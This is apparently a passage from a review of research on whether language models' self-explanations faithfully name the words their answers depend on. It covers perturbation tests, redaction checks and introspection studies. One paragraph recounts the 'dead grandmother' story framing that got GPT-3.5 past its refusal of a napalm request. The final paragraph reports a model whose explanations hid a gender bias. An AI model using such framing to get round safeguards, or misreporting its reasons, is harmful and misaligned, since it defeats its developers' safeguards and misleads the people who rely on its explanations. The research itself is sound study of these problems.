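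They then compared ChatGPT's scores with leave-one-out and LIME, measuring the effect of removing words by the change in ChatGPT's stated confidence. In the table, "top-word flips" is the share of labels that changed when the top-ranked word was removed, and "share to flip" is the fraction of words that had to be removed before the label changed. Higher is better for comprehensiveness and top-word flips, and lower is better for the other two.

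| Order and method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Top-word flips | Share to flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation first: leave-one-out | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Explanation first: LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Explanation first: ChatGPT's scores | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Label first: leave-one-out | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Label first: LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
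| Label first: ChatGPT's scores | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

No method was best on every test. Leave-one-out had the most top-word flips, as expected of a method that removes one word at a time. In a fifth test, which compared each ranking with the effects of deleting single words, the correlation was close to zero for every method.

The short lists had the best sufficiency of any method, at 0.27 with the explanation first and 0.25 with the label first. Their comprehensiveness was only 0.10 and 0.11, compared with 0.17 and 0.18 for LIME. The words ChatGPT named supported the label fairly well by themselves, but the rest of the sentence often supported it too.

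Although the methods had similar faithfulness scores, Huang and colleagues found high disagreement between every pair of methods about which words were important, using the agreement measures of Krishna and colleagues. They suggest that the tests may be unable to tell good explanations from bad ones, or that all the methods may be mediocre and a much better one may exist.

The clearest difference was in the number of queries and the time required. The standard LIME software uses 5,000 altered texts per explanation, and each would have needed a separate query to ChatGPT. Huang and colleagues cut this to ten per token, but LIME still averaged 183 queries and about 20 minutes per sentence. ChatGPT gave its scores and the label in a single reply, so the researchers suggest the scores as a substitute for LIME that takes less computation.

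That suggestion is tentative because ChatGPT matched a weakened version of LIME, whose scores are noisier with 183 altered texts than with 5,000. The comparison also didn't include a random ranking, so it can't show whether any of the three methods did better than chance.

### Each prompt makes a different model

Huang and colleagues point out that a language model's output depends on its prompt as well as its weights, so changing the prompt in effect creates a different model. With one prompt the model labelled 92 per cent of the 100 sentences correctly, and with another 80 per cent, so at least 12 sentences must have received different labels. An explanation obtained with one prompt may therefore describe a prediction that the model would not have made with another.

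For this reason, they ran leave-one-out and LIME separately with each scoring prompt. To measure the effect of deleting "like" from "I really like this movie", they kept all the instructions about scores, even though they didn't need the new scores. They couldn't do the same for the short lists, because asking for a list requires a different prompt. They ignored that difference and treated the lists as if an outside explainer had written them.

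The paper gives the length of a short list as min(1, ⌊L/5⌋), where L is the number of words in the input and the brackets mean rounding down. This formula never allows more than one word, but the paper's own examples call for three. The intended formula was probably max(1, ⌊L/5⌋), which gives three words for the 17-word sentence about "rhythms".

The second detail concerns the label flips. The printed formula for short lists counts a number above 0.5 as a positive label, but the prompts ask for ChatGPT's confidence in whichever label it chose. Without a conversion, a negative label with a confidence of 0.7 would count as positive. The printed predictions don't make clear which kind of number ChatGPT gave. A review saying the story "flattens instead of sharpens" got 0.70, which looks like confidence in a negative label, while one describing "a hideous, confusing spectacle" got 0.00, which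 looks like a rating of how positive the review is.

### Round numbers and predictions that barely move

ChatGPT's scores tended to be round numbers such as 0.5 and 0.75. Sentences averaged 18.2 words but only 2.72 distinct scores (about seven words per score) when the explanation came first, and 5.69 when the label came first. The tests remove words in ranked order, so Huang and colleagues broke ties at random, which made much of each ranking arbitrary.

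The researchers tried to get finer scores by adding worked examples with numbers such as 0.825 to the prompt, but ChatGPT largely copied the numbers. In the conversation they published, "the" has a score of 0.033 in one example, and ChatGPT then gave the same score to 15 of the 25 words and punctuation marks in a new sentence. It gave "great" 0.825, also copied from an example. The researchers went back to prompts without examples.

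ChatGPT's stated confidence was just as coarse. Removing a single word left it unchanged for 82.6 per cent of words when the explanation came first and 54.5 per cent when the label came first. For the review "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever", the prediction was 0.90. Deleting "ever" did not change it, and deleting "greatest" as well lowered it only to 0.80. It stayed at 0.80 after further deletions left only "One of the , movies".

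These two problems explain why the tests could hardly distinguish good explanations from bad ones. If removing almost any word leaves the confidence unchanged, a ranking that puts the most important word first scores no better than one that puts it last. In earlier work on a fine-tuned RoBERTa model, removing the top-ranked word flipped about 25 per cent of labels, compared with 7 to 18 per cent here. The similar scores for ChatGPT's explanations and LIME are therefore weak evidence that the two are equally faithful.

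Huang and colleagues think ChatGPT treats a missing word as a small typing error, as a person would. That may partly explain why its stated confidence stayed the same, but the model's underlying probabilities may still have changed. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that newer models also give round numbers. Qwen3-32B gave only eight different confidences on a set of film reviews, and more than half of them were exactly 95 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved similarly.

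They recovered much finer values from the probabilities of the digits:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit is d) + Σ d × P(units digit is d)

Suppose a model writes "95", with a probability of 0.7 that the first digit is 9, 0.3 that it is 8, and 1 that the second digit is 5. The formula gives 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 5 = 92. On the film reviews, this increased the number of distinct values from eight to 630 without any extra queries. The formula treats the two digits as independent, which is only approximately true, and it needs token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide.

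With confidences this fine, leave-one-out could detect changes that Huang and colleagues would have recorded as zero. The same formula could also give finer importance scores, but Merdjanovska and colleagues didn't test that, and finer scores aren't necessarily more accurate.

### A report instead of an experiment

Better numbers would make named lists easier to test, but they would still be a different kind of evidence from measured scores.

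| | Leave-one-out | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the score | The difference between two outputs | Text the model writes |
| Meaning of the score | The change when the word goes | Whatever the prompt and the model make of "important" |
| Queries for an 18-word sentence | 19 | 1 |
| Access needed | Text, but probabilities are much better | Text |

Leave-one-out is an experiment because it compares the model's output with and without a word. A model asked to name the important words processes only the full input, so its list is a report, or at best a prediction of the experiment's result.

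The difference between asking for important words and measuring their effect is clearest when no word affects the prediction. Fayyaz and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on pairs of sentences that the models had to classify as agreeing, contradicting or neither. Both models were so biased towards particular labels that masking every word of the sentences changed none of their predictions. Deleting words and checking whether the label changed would have given every word a score of zero. When asked for the important words, the models still listed some, since the request implies that there are some.

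Fayyaz and colleagues see this as a failure of the test, and they fine-tuned the models before relying on it. Herrewijnen and colleagues also think such tests are poorly suited to language models, but they acknowledge that when a prediction stays the same after the named words are removed, that can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. This seems right, at least for a reader who wants to know what the label depended on.

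The scores a model writes also don't measure a defined quantity. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, asked three models whether two records described the same thing, such as a camera, and how much each word contributed to the answer. Their prompts described what the scores should represent but gave no rule for calculating them, because the researchers wanted to see what the models would produce on their own.

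They then asked each model how it had calculated its scores, and collected 20 replies from each. Claude 4.6 Sonnet consistently described a rule of thumb, in which details that differ between the records get positive scores and details that match get negative ones. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and even supplied the formulas, though in several replies it called its numbers "illustrative placeholders". LIME requires running a model on many altered texts, so ChatGPT-5 can't have used it for scores that it wrote in a single reply. Llama-3.1-8B described various incompatible methods.

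The rankings also changed with the style of the prompt. Teofili and colleagues compared a plain prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one with ten worked examples. For Claude and Llama, the correlation between the rankings from two prompts was often between 0 and 0.5, and for ChatGPT-5 it averaged about 0.6. Some of this variation could be real, if changing the prompt also changes which words the model relies on. But someone who sees only one ranking can't tell how much it depends on the prompt's wording.

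A prompt can at least define "important", for example by asking which single word, if deleted, would be most likely to change the label. The answer would still be the model's own report, but it would make a specific claim that could be checked with one more query, with that word deleted.

While a transformer writes an explanation of its prediction, its attention layers can still use the internal vectors it computed for the text and the label, so some information about the decision may be available. It is less clear whether training has taught the model to use that information to describe the decision accurately. Herrewijnen and colleagues go slightly too far in arguing that a model can't report on its decision because it writes the explanation by the same process as the prediction, without access to information about that process.

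The model has learned from its training what human explanations look like. A model trained on many film reviews can identify "boring" as a good reason for a negative label without using information about its own calculations. Huang and colleagues saw the copied scores as a sign that ChatGPT was imitating the explanations people gave it. They call this a fundamental flaw because the explanation should reflect the model's own reasoning.

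Brandl and Eberle found mostly moderate agreement between the words models named for English film reviews and the words people marked. Their gradient-based scores were often highest for very different tokens, including the marker at the start of the text. In the forced-labour articles, "Reuters", "CNN" and parts of web addresses also scored highly. The named words are much easier to read, but asking a model for evidence from an article is unlikely to reveal that a publisher's name or a formatting token affected the label.

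Prompts can make a model's explanations more like human ones without making them more faithful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit a text so that their own prediction would change. Edits guided by a rationale more closely matched the evidence people had marked, but were less faithful to the model.

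## Checking a named list by redacting its words

If a model's answer depended on the words it names, hiding those words should make the answer hard or impossible to give. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) turns this idea into a check that needs only a chat interface. An earlier version of the paper was called *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, which is also the main title of a ChatGPT study by Huang and colleagues, so the two are easy to confuse.

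### How the check works

For a film review, the steps are:

1. Ask for the review's sentiment and allow four answers: "positive", "negative", "neutral" and "unknown". Mention that the text may contain redacted words.
2. In a new session, give the model the review again and ask for the most important words, meaning those without which the sentiment could not be determined.
3. Replace the named words with "[REDACTED]" wherever they occur.
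4. In a third session, repeat the prompt from step 1 with the redacted review.

If the model now answers "unknown", the list passes. If it gives the original label again, the list fails.

Step 4 needs a new session because the original review would otherwise still be in the model's input, where the model could read the hidden words. Madsen and colleagues also warn that a model might change its answer only because an earlier message asked it to. If a chat product carries information from one conversation to the next, that feature needs to be off.

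Without the "unknown" option, a model has to choose a label even when it has no evidence. If it guessed evenly between "positive" and "negative", it would give the original label half the time, and half of the accurate lists would fail. A "neutral" answer is harder to interpret, since a model might choose it for a review whose opinion words are blank. Anyone repeating the check should decide beforehand whether that counts as a pass.

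The marker keeps the sentence grammatical. Steps 1 and 4 use the same prompt so that only the text changes. Every prompt includes an instruction not to explain the answer, because the check can't verify any further explanation.

Step 2 runs in its own session, so the label the model gave is not in its context when it writes the list. Asking for the words in the same session, after the label, would be a better way to explain that label, as long as step 4 still runs in a new session.

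### Results for Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral

Madsen and colleagues used four datasets to test chat models from 2023 that are long out of date: Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral (7 billion).

| Dataset | Task | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Sentiment of a film review | 25,000 |
| bAbI-1 | Where someone is, from a very short artificial story | 1,000 |
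| MCTest | Multiple-choice question about a story | 600 |
| RTE | Whether a statement follows from a passage | 277 |

They redacted only the review, story or passage and left the question or statement intact.

The results varied too much between models and tasks for an average to be useful. The words named by Llama 2 70B generally passed on RTE and bAbI-1 but not on the other two datasets. Llama 2 7B did very poorly, yet Mistral, which is no larger, was far better than every other model at naming the words behind a film review's sentiment. The paper shows the pass rates only as bar charts, without the numbers.

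The success on bAbI-1 is unsurprising because the stories contain little relevant information. In one example, Mary goes back to the office and John goes back to the bathroom, and only "Mary" and "office" matter for answering where Mary is.

Madsen and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt on Llama 2 70B to see whether a different wording would produce better lists. The versions used either "[REDACTED]" or "[REMOVED]" as the marker, and asked about the sentiment in general, the sentiment "you" would assign or the sentiment a human would assign. The wording made little difference. The researchers had thought the "you" version might matter if the model could predict its own behaviour, so the result is weak evidence that Llama 2 wasn't using special knowledge of itself.

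Madsen and colleagues discarded refusals and every example the model had misclassified. They dropped the errors because of another part of the study, in which models had to edit a text so that their answer would change. If a model already classifies a positive review as negative, and the prompt asks for an edit that makes it negative, the model can pass without changing anything. Named lists don't have this problem, and a developer debugging a model will care most about its errors. Dropping the errors also means that each model's pass rate comes from a different set of texts. The researchers acknowledge that this makes comparisons harder, since many of the models had low accuracy.

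### When the model redacts the text itself

In a second version of the check, the model returns the text with the important words replaced by the marker, so there is no need to match a list against the text. That matching can fail. In one RTE example, Llama 2 70B named "rival(s)", which didn't match "rivals" in the passage, so the word stayed visible.

Llama 2 70B's pass rates were similar to those for named lists. Falcon 40B did much better at redacting than at listing on IMDB and MCTest, but on bAbI-1 it did worse than the smaller Falcon. Madsen and colleagues suggest that redaction may be easier because language models are good at copying text.

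Redaction went badly in one printed example, a review of a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly. The reviewer calls the film "awful" and "the worst film I have seen in a long time". Llama 2 70B named "awful" and "worst" when it listed the important words, but when it redacted the review, it left both in place and hid "America", "Irish" and part of Kelly's name. The model may have taken "redact" in its everyday sense of removing names and other identifying details from a document before release. If so, it misunderstood the instruction, and the failure is weak evidence about whether it could identify the words that mattered. Asking it to "replace" or "hide" the words would have been a useful comparison.

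### Passes and failures that mislead

A list that names every word in the text would pass, because nobody can judge a review that consists entirely of blanks. Madsen and colleagues say they didn't see models redact whole texts, but lists with fewer unnecessary words can also pass. In the story about Mary, Llama 2 70B named "back" and "office". The list passed because "office" was hidden, even though "back" is irrelevant. The list with "rival(s)" also passed, although it had eight entries, including Google, Yahoo and Lycos, and the statement was about the storage capacity of Microsoft's Hotmail.

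Redundancy causes the opposite mistake. If a review contains both "boring" and "dull", hiding only "boring" may not change the prediction. Strictly, a list that names only "boring" should fail, because the prompt asked for words without which the sentiment could not be determined. The Ned Kelly list failed in this way. With "awful" and "worst" hidden, the review still contained complaints that an Australian story seemed to be set in America and that its hero had an Irish accent, and Llama 2 again classified it as "negative".

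In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) tested Tulu-2, an adapted version of Llama 2, on 1,000 short social media posts. They used leave-one-out to find the most important word in each post, replacing each word in turn with the marker. Hiding the most important word changed the label in only 34.2 per cent of cases for the 7-billion-parameter model and 30.4 per cent for the 13-billion one. With two possible labels, hardly any other single word could have done better, so even a perfect one-word answer would fail about two thirds of the time. The words the models named themselves changed the label in 12.4 and 13.4 per cent of cases, which is less poor than it first appears, because the best achievable rate was only about a third.

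The redaction marker alone can also produce a pass, because a row of blanks suggests that something important is missing and the prompt offers "unknown" as an answer. In one RTE example, Llama 2 70B's justification for "unknown" was partly that there were "several blank spaces" where important information might have been. Madsen and colleagues found that mentioning redaction in the prompt made little difference to accuracy, but the texts in that test had no blanks, so it doesn't show how blanks affect the model's answers.

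In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) object more generally that tests of this type measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether an explanation matches the model's inner workings. Madsen and colleagues partly concede this, noting that a model could pass by imitating people well enough in both the classification and the explanation. The objection is correct, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the answer depended on the named words, because an accurate list tells them that however the model produced it.

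### Redacting random words as a control

The study's most important gap is the lack of a comparison with random words. Fixing this would require redacting the same number of randomly chosen words in a second copy of each text, then classifying that copy with the same prompt in another new session. Basu and Chakraborty used the same kind of comparison for measured scores.

Suppose a model answers "unknown" for 70 of 100 reviews when we hide the words it named, and for 25 of the same 100 when we hide random words.

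| Redacted words | "Unknown" answers per 100 reviews |
|---|---|
| Named by the model | 70 |
| Random | 25 |
| Difference | 45 |

The 45-point difference is the evidence that the named words mattered more than other words. Its margin of error is roughly 12 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent. If redacting random words had produced 65 "unknown" answers, the same pass rate of 70 would have been almost no evidence that the named words mattered more.

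This control also corrects for the length of the list. If the random words are drawn from the whole text, including the named words, a list of every word produces the same redacted copy as its control, so the difference is zero. Both copies should have the same number of blanks, which can be more than the number of named words. "Back" and "office" produced three blanks because "back" occurred twice.

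Random selection often picks words such as "the" and "of", which are easy to guess from context. A stricter control would also match the type of word. If the model named adjectives, the control would replace other adjectives with the marker. For the Ned Kelly review, it would compare "awful" and "worst" with words such as "important" and "long".

Redacting the entire text once is also useful, because no list can pass if the model keeps its answer even then, as happened with the models that Fayyaz and colleagues tested before fine-tuning. If the model answers "unknown" for only 75 of 100 fully redacted reviews, a pass rate of 70% is close to the maximum.

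None of this solves the problem of redundancy. One option is to give the model the redacted text, ask which of the remaining words matter, redact those too, and repeat until it answers "unknown". This is similar to Recursive ROAR but without the retraining. The randomly redacted copy then needs as many redactions as all the rounds combined.

### What a failure means

Madsen and colleagues consider a failed check less informative than a pass. A failure shows that one prompt produced a list that didn't match the model's behaviour, but another prompt might have worked, so it doesn't show that the model can't explain itself. Their view would be reasonable if the check had a control. Without one, a pass could come from an overlong list or from the blanks themselves.

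They still treat a single unreliable prompt as a serious problem, because ordinary users can't tell which prompts produce faithful explanations. This seems right for a product that people already use. They conclude that people shouldn't trust models' self-explanations in general, including free-form ones that this check can't test. The results support caution but can't show that free-form explanations are equally unfaithful.

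Other limits come from how they ran the study. The check gives each list only a pass or fail, which hides smaller effects. They also ran each prompt only once, with little randomness in the model's replies. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that one run can't be definitive evidence of faithfulness, because both the answer and the explanation can vary. For an important case, repeating steps 2 to 4 ten times would show whether the result is stable.

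### Newer evidence

Madsen and colleagues left out ChatGPT and GPT-4, partly because OpenAI updated those models so often that nobody could have reproduced the results. They also worried that the licence terms could make them liable for damages if they published unfavourable findings.

The experiments by Doi and colleagues are more recent, but their models also date from 2023. Before any extra training, the models passed this often when they could name or redact only one word:

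| Task | 7B, named | 7B, self-redacted | 13B, named | 13B, self-redacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of posts | 12.0% | 10.2% | 14.0% | 11.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 19.9% | 24.4% | 17.7% | 31.7% |
| News topics | 24.8% | 23.7% | 18.5% | 14.9% |

When the models could choose any number of words for the posts, named lists passed 21.6 and 23.4 per cent of the time, but self-redaction passed only 7.4 and 12.5 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2024 results, because Doi and colleagues asked for the words in the same session as the label and counted any change of label as a pass. In the one-word experiments, they also excluded replies with more than one word, since a long list could pass unfairly.

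*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more encouraging results for newer models, including Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and proprietary ones, but it uses the same kind of test as Hong and Roth instead of the redaction check. The explanations raised the accuracy of other models' predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and, for the best models, corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. Larger Qwen models did better, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size.

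An explanation can help with prediction and still fail the redaction check. If it cites a review's "boring" plot, it helps someone guess the model's label for a similar review, even if the word "dull" would have led to the same label with "boring" redacted. The gains are a reason to expect better lists from newer models, but they don't show how often those lists would pass. Testing that on 100 reviews with the random-word control takes only 400 queries.

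## Whether models name the words that change their answers

A model that lists the important words in a text might use information about its own calculations to report what its output depended on. Or it might name the words a person would find relevant, which requires no such information. The redaction check of Madsen, Chandar and Reddy can't distinguish between the two, because a good guess leads to the same redactions as an accurate report.

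### What each hypothesis predicts

For "The movie was boring but visually ok", both hypotheses predict the same list, because "boring" probably drives the label and most people would pick it too. The predictions differ only when a model relies on words that people wouldn't pick.

| Situation | If the model reports its own dependence | If it names what a person would find relevant |
|---|---|---|
| An opinion word drives the label | It names the opinion word | It names the opinion word |
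| A filler word drives the label | It names the filler word | It names opinion words |
| A relevant-looking word has no effect | It leaves the word out | It names the word |
| Two models depend on different words | Their lists differ | Their lists are much the same |

Easy sentiment examples therefore provide poor evidence. Brandl and Eberle counted which words people and four models picked most often from short film comments. "Best", "funny", "bad" and "beautifully" were near the top for people and every model.

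### The argument from training

Agarwal and colleagues argue that training favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. Language models first learn to continue trillions of tokens of human text, so their explanations resemble human explanations by default. Developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's replies and training makes replies like the highly rated ones more likely. Agarwal and colleagues think this rewards plausibility and could conflict with faithfulness.

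The argument about incentives is persuasive. Someone rating a list of important words can see whether "boring" is a sensible reason for a negative label, but can't see whether the label depended on it. If the label depended on "but", a list naming "but" would probably be rated lower than one naming "boring". However, weak incentives for faithfulness don't show that the lists are wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues' example is also weaker than they suggest. GPT-3.5 refused to explain how to make napalm and named "produce" and "napalm" as the important words. It complied when the user put the same request into a story about a dead grandmother. They infer that the refusal didn't depend on the word "napalm", since the second prompt also contained it. But the word could have caused the first refusal even if the story outweighed it in the second prompt. Deleting "napalm" from the plain request would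 have tested their claim directly.

A good reply to the general argument is that the model learned from human text how people decide, as well as how they explain their decisions. If a model has learned to treat "boring" as criticism, it will probably rely on the word when it labels a review. A human-sounding explanation that names the word will then be correct, even if the model didn't inspect its own processing to produce it.

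*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 argument that people often lack direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and explain them using general beliefs about how such decisions are made. Later work qualified this by suggesting that people may be able to report information they attended to, even if they can't report how they used it. A model could likewise combine some information about its own processing with general knowledge when it explains an answer.

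But this reply holds only for explanations of human-like decisions. It fails when a model relies on a leftover "3 out of 10" rating or a quirk of message headers, which are the cases a developer most needs to find.

### Testing for self-access

A good guess can be accurate, so accuracy alone can't show that a model has access to its own workings. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) makes this point about self-reports in general. A better test compares two very similar models, A and B. If model A has special access to itself, its reports should match its own behaviour more closely than they match model B's.

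Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, ran this test on grammar and word prediction, with 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. For grammar, they used pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical. They measured each model's preference in two ways:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

prompted preference = log P(model answers "1") − log P(model answers "2")

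For the second measure, Song and colleagues prompted each model with questions such as which of two sentences is better English, and averaged the results over both orders of the sentences. They then correlated each model's prompted preferences with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model.

A small Qwen model might predict itself better than it predicts a huge Llama model just because the two differ so much. To account for similarity, Song and colleagues included copies of the same model that had started training from different random numbers. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers predicted the other's probabilities, but Song and colleagues found no extra advantage when a model predicted itself. The models were good at the task, so a failure to understand the questions doesn't explain the result.

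Judging grammar differs from naming important words, and other experiments have found that models have some access to their own workings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, calls the results mixed. The study's design is useful here because if a model's list of important words describes another model's behaviour as well as its own, the list is unlikely to be a report of how the model reached its answer.

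### Influential words that models dismiss

Jiang and colleagues tested whether models recognise the words that influence their answers, including filler words. They used two Qwen-3.5 models (4 and 9 billion parameters) and two Gemma-3 models (12 and 27 billion). The questions came from GSM8K (school maths problems), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MMLU (questions across many exam subjects).

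They measured a prompt word's influence by deleting it and recording the absolute change in the average log probability per token of the original response, including both the written reasoning and the final answer. They counted a word as influential if this change was at least 0.1, which corresponds to a change of about 10 per cent in a typical token's probability. Over a response of 100 tokens, a change of 0.1 makes the exact response about 22,000 times more or less likely, though the model might still write a paraphrase with the same answer.

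Jiang and colleagues then showed the model its prompt with one influential word marked, along with its response, and asked whether the response depended on that word. The models answered no for 9.1 to 68.0 per cent of the influential words, depending on the model and dataset. The table shows how this share changed at higher thresholds, with the number of words in brackets.

| Model and dataset | 0.1 or more | 0.3 or more |
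|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B, TruthfulQA | 68.0% (269) | 40.0% (55) |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, GSM8K | 38.5% (174) | 43.5% (69) |
| Gemma-3-12B, TruthfulQA | 26.5% (226) | 6.5% (31) |
| Gemma-3-27B, TruthfulQA | 19.8% (308) | 1.4% (73) |

The models generally dismissed a smaller share of stronger influences than of weaker ones, except for the larger Qwen model on maths problems. Either hypothesis would predict this general pattern if the most influential words are numbers and names, which a person would also consider relevant.

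The prompt makes these results hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues asked the model whether the response uses the word's value or specific meaning to reach its claims, which isn't what the influence score measures. They also told the model that common words such as "the" and "and" are almost always filler, and gave examples. A model that follows these instructions will dismiss "and" however much the word affected the response. They acknowledge the bias and didn't try a more neutral prompt.

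A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers used words in the written reasoning whose deletion changed the most likely next word. For example, deleting "and" changed it from "complete" to "significant". They marked each word and asked the model whether deleting it would change the next word. The correct answer was always yes, but the Qwen models answered no in 31.3 to 79.7 per cent of cases and the Gemma models in 10.7 to 46.4 per cent. The larger model in each family did no better overall.

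These figures are the most direct evidence that models fail to recognise what influences them, but Jiang and colleagues asked only about words that had an influence. A model that always answered yes would have made no errors, so Gemma's lower error rate could reflect either self-knowledge or a greater tendency to say yes. To distinguish the two, the study needed a control that asked the same question about words whose deletion changed nothing.

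Predicting the next word after a deletion is also very hard when two candidates are nearly tied, as they were with "and". A person who had written that sentence could hardly have said which single word made the difference. A model that fails this test might still be able to name the main reason for a film label.

### Whose judgement the model gives

To see whether the models' verdicts were peculiar to them, Jiang and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5.6, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and people. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

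κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The models' verdicts about their own words agreed with those of the three outside judges at a kappa of 0.55 to 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-5.6 and Gemini agreed with each other slightly more, at 0.68 to 0.72. People also reviewed 150 influential words that Qwen-3.5-4B had dismissed, and judged 87 per cent of them unnecessary for that step of the reasoning.

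Jiang and colleagues treat this agreement as a sign that the verdicts are sound. It also fits the second hypothesis well, since the models dismissed the words that people and other models would dismiss. Every one of these words had changed the model's prediction, so a model with good access to its own calculations should have said yes more often than outsiders did. Agreement figures can't show whether that happened.

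Jiang and colleagues also used the verdicts to correct the models' answers. They found the most influential of the prompt words that the model had labeled irrelevant, set the model's stored vectors for that word to zero, and had the model answer again. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K with different choices of word.

| Suppressed word | Qwen-3.5-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 86.5% |
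| Most influential word | 44.2% | 67.9% |
| Random candidate word | 73.5% | 84.2% |
| Most influential word the model called necessary | 71.7% | 82.0% |
| Most influential word the model called irrelevant | 81.2% | 87.8% |

Suppressing the most influential word hurt performance badly, probably because that word was often a number in the problem. Suppressing a word the model had called irrelevant improved performance, so the model's judgments contain useful information about which words ought to matter. For some comparisons, the paper mentions a separate rule that protected numbers, which may account for some of the improvement.

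The verdicts can also come from another model. When GPT-5.6 or Gemini supplied them, Qwen's accuracy rose slightly further, to 82.7 and 83.0 per cent, and Gemma's stayed about the same. The verdict therefore seems to be a judgement about the problem, which another capable model can make just as well. A sensible way to explain an output with this method is to look for words that have high measured influence but that the model labels irrelevant, since these may be shortcuts or accidents of wording.

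### Named words and human annotations

Brandl and Eberle started with the words that models named and checked whether those words affected the answer. The 2026 version of their study tests Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Mistral models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. It uses film comments in English, Danish and Italian, news articles about forced labour, and claims about climate change. After a model classified a text correctly, the researchers asked it for the words or passages that supported its answer.

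The researchers first compared the words the model named with those people had marked. Suppose a comment has 20 words, and a person and the model each pick three, two of them the same. They agree on 18 of the 20 words, but they would agree on about 15 by chance because both leave most words unmarked. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.61.

| Texts | Average length in tokens | Kappa between models and people |
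|---|---|---|
| English film comments | 21 | mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Forced labour, sexual or physical violence | 945 | 0.27 to 0.41 |
| Forced labour, abuse of vulnerability | 945 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Climate claims | 200 | 0.12 to 0.24 |

Results for Danish and Italian film comments were similar to those for English, except that agreement was lower for Mistral in both languages (0.32 and 0.31) and for Gemma in Danish (0.33). The lengths for forced labour are the average for the whole set of articles. Agreement was higher for violence than for vulnerability, probably because articles about violence contain obvious words such as "sexual" and "abuse".

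Low agreement with people is only weak evidence that the models were reporting something of their own rather than imitating people, because people also disagreed with one another about the harder texts. The three people who marked the climate texts agreed with one another at only 0.36, so even a model that perfectly imitated a typical annotator would have scored low.

More accurate models also didn't always agree more with people about which words were evidence. Gemma was among the worst at classifying the forced-labour articles but had some of the highest agreement with the people who marked them. Picking the evidence a person would pick may therefore be partly separate from making the decision, though Brandl and Eberle asked for evidence only when the model's answer was right.

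### Do the named words affect the answer?

To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked words in the film comments and forced-labour articles and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell relative to the alternative. Masking the words the models had named had a large effect, especially within the first 5 to 10 per cent of the text. It lowered the probability faster than masking the tokens ranked highest by relevance propagation or input × gradient.

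The comparison favours the named words. The models had given them in no particular order, so Brandl and Eberle searched for the order that would do the most damage. They masked the named token with the largest effect, tested the remaining ones to find the next, and so on, in groups of three for the long articles. For the computed scores, they masked tokens in the order the scores ranked them. With the named words masked in random order, the early drop was much smaller.

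If none of the named words had mattered, no order would have produced a steep fall. The result therefore shows that a named list usually contains some highly influential words, but not that the model could identify which ones they were.

The words that people marked are a fairer comparison, since Brandl and Eberle ordered them by the same search. The words that models named were at least as influential, and sometimes more so in the long articles. That could be a sign of self-knowledge. It could also happen if the models named more words, giving the search more to choose from, or if language models share ideas about evidence that differ slightly from ours.

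The study's prompt wording and choice of texts also limit what it can show about the two hypotheses. Asking for evidence may lead the model to name words that support the label, as a human annotator would, rather than words that changed its answer. Leaving out misclassified texts removes many of the cases where the model's reasons are likely to differ from a person's.

The computed scores failed more obviously because they were often higher for the start marker and publishers' names than for evidence. In the articles, common function words made up only 12 to 25 per cent of the top tokens from relevance propagation, compared with 34 to 39 per cent of the words people chose and 35 to 38 per cent of the words models chose.

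Brandl and Eberle suggest that the scores reflect low-level processing. A model may well need the start marker to function, but the marker is present in every input, so it can't explain why two articles get different labels. Anyone using such scores should remove template tokens from the ranking before comparing it with the words the model named. A publisher's name should stay in, since a model could have learned to associate certain outlets with certain labels.

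### Influences that explanations leave out

The two hypotheses' predictions differ most clearly when an answer depends on something people would consider irrelevant or improper. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74 per cent of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the candidate who was now the woman 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited skills, personality and age, but never gender.

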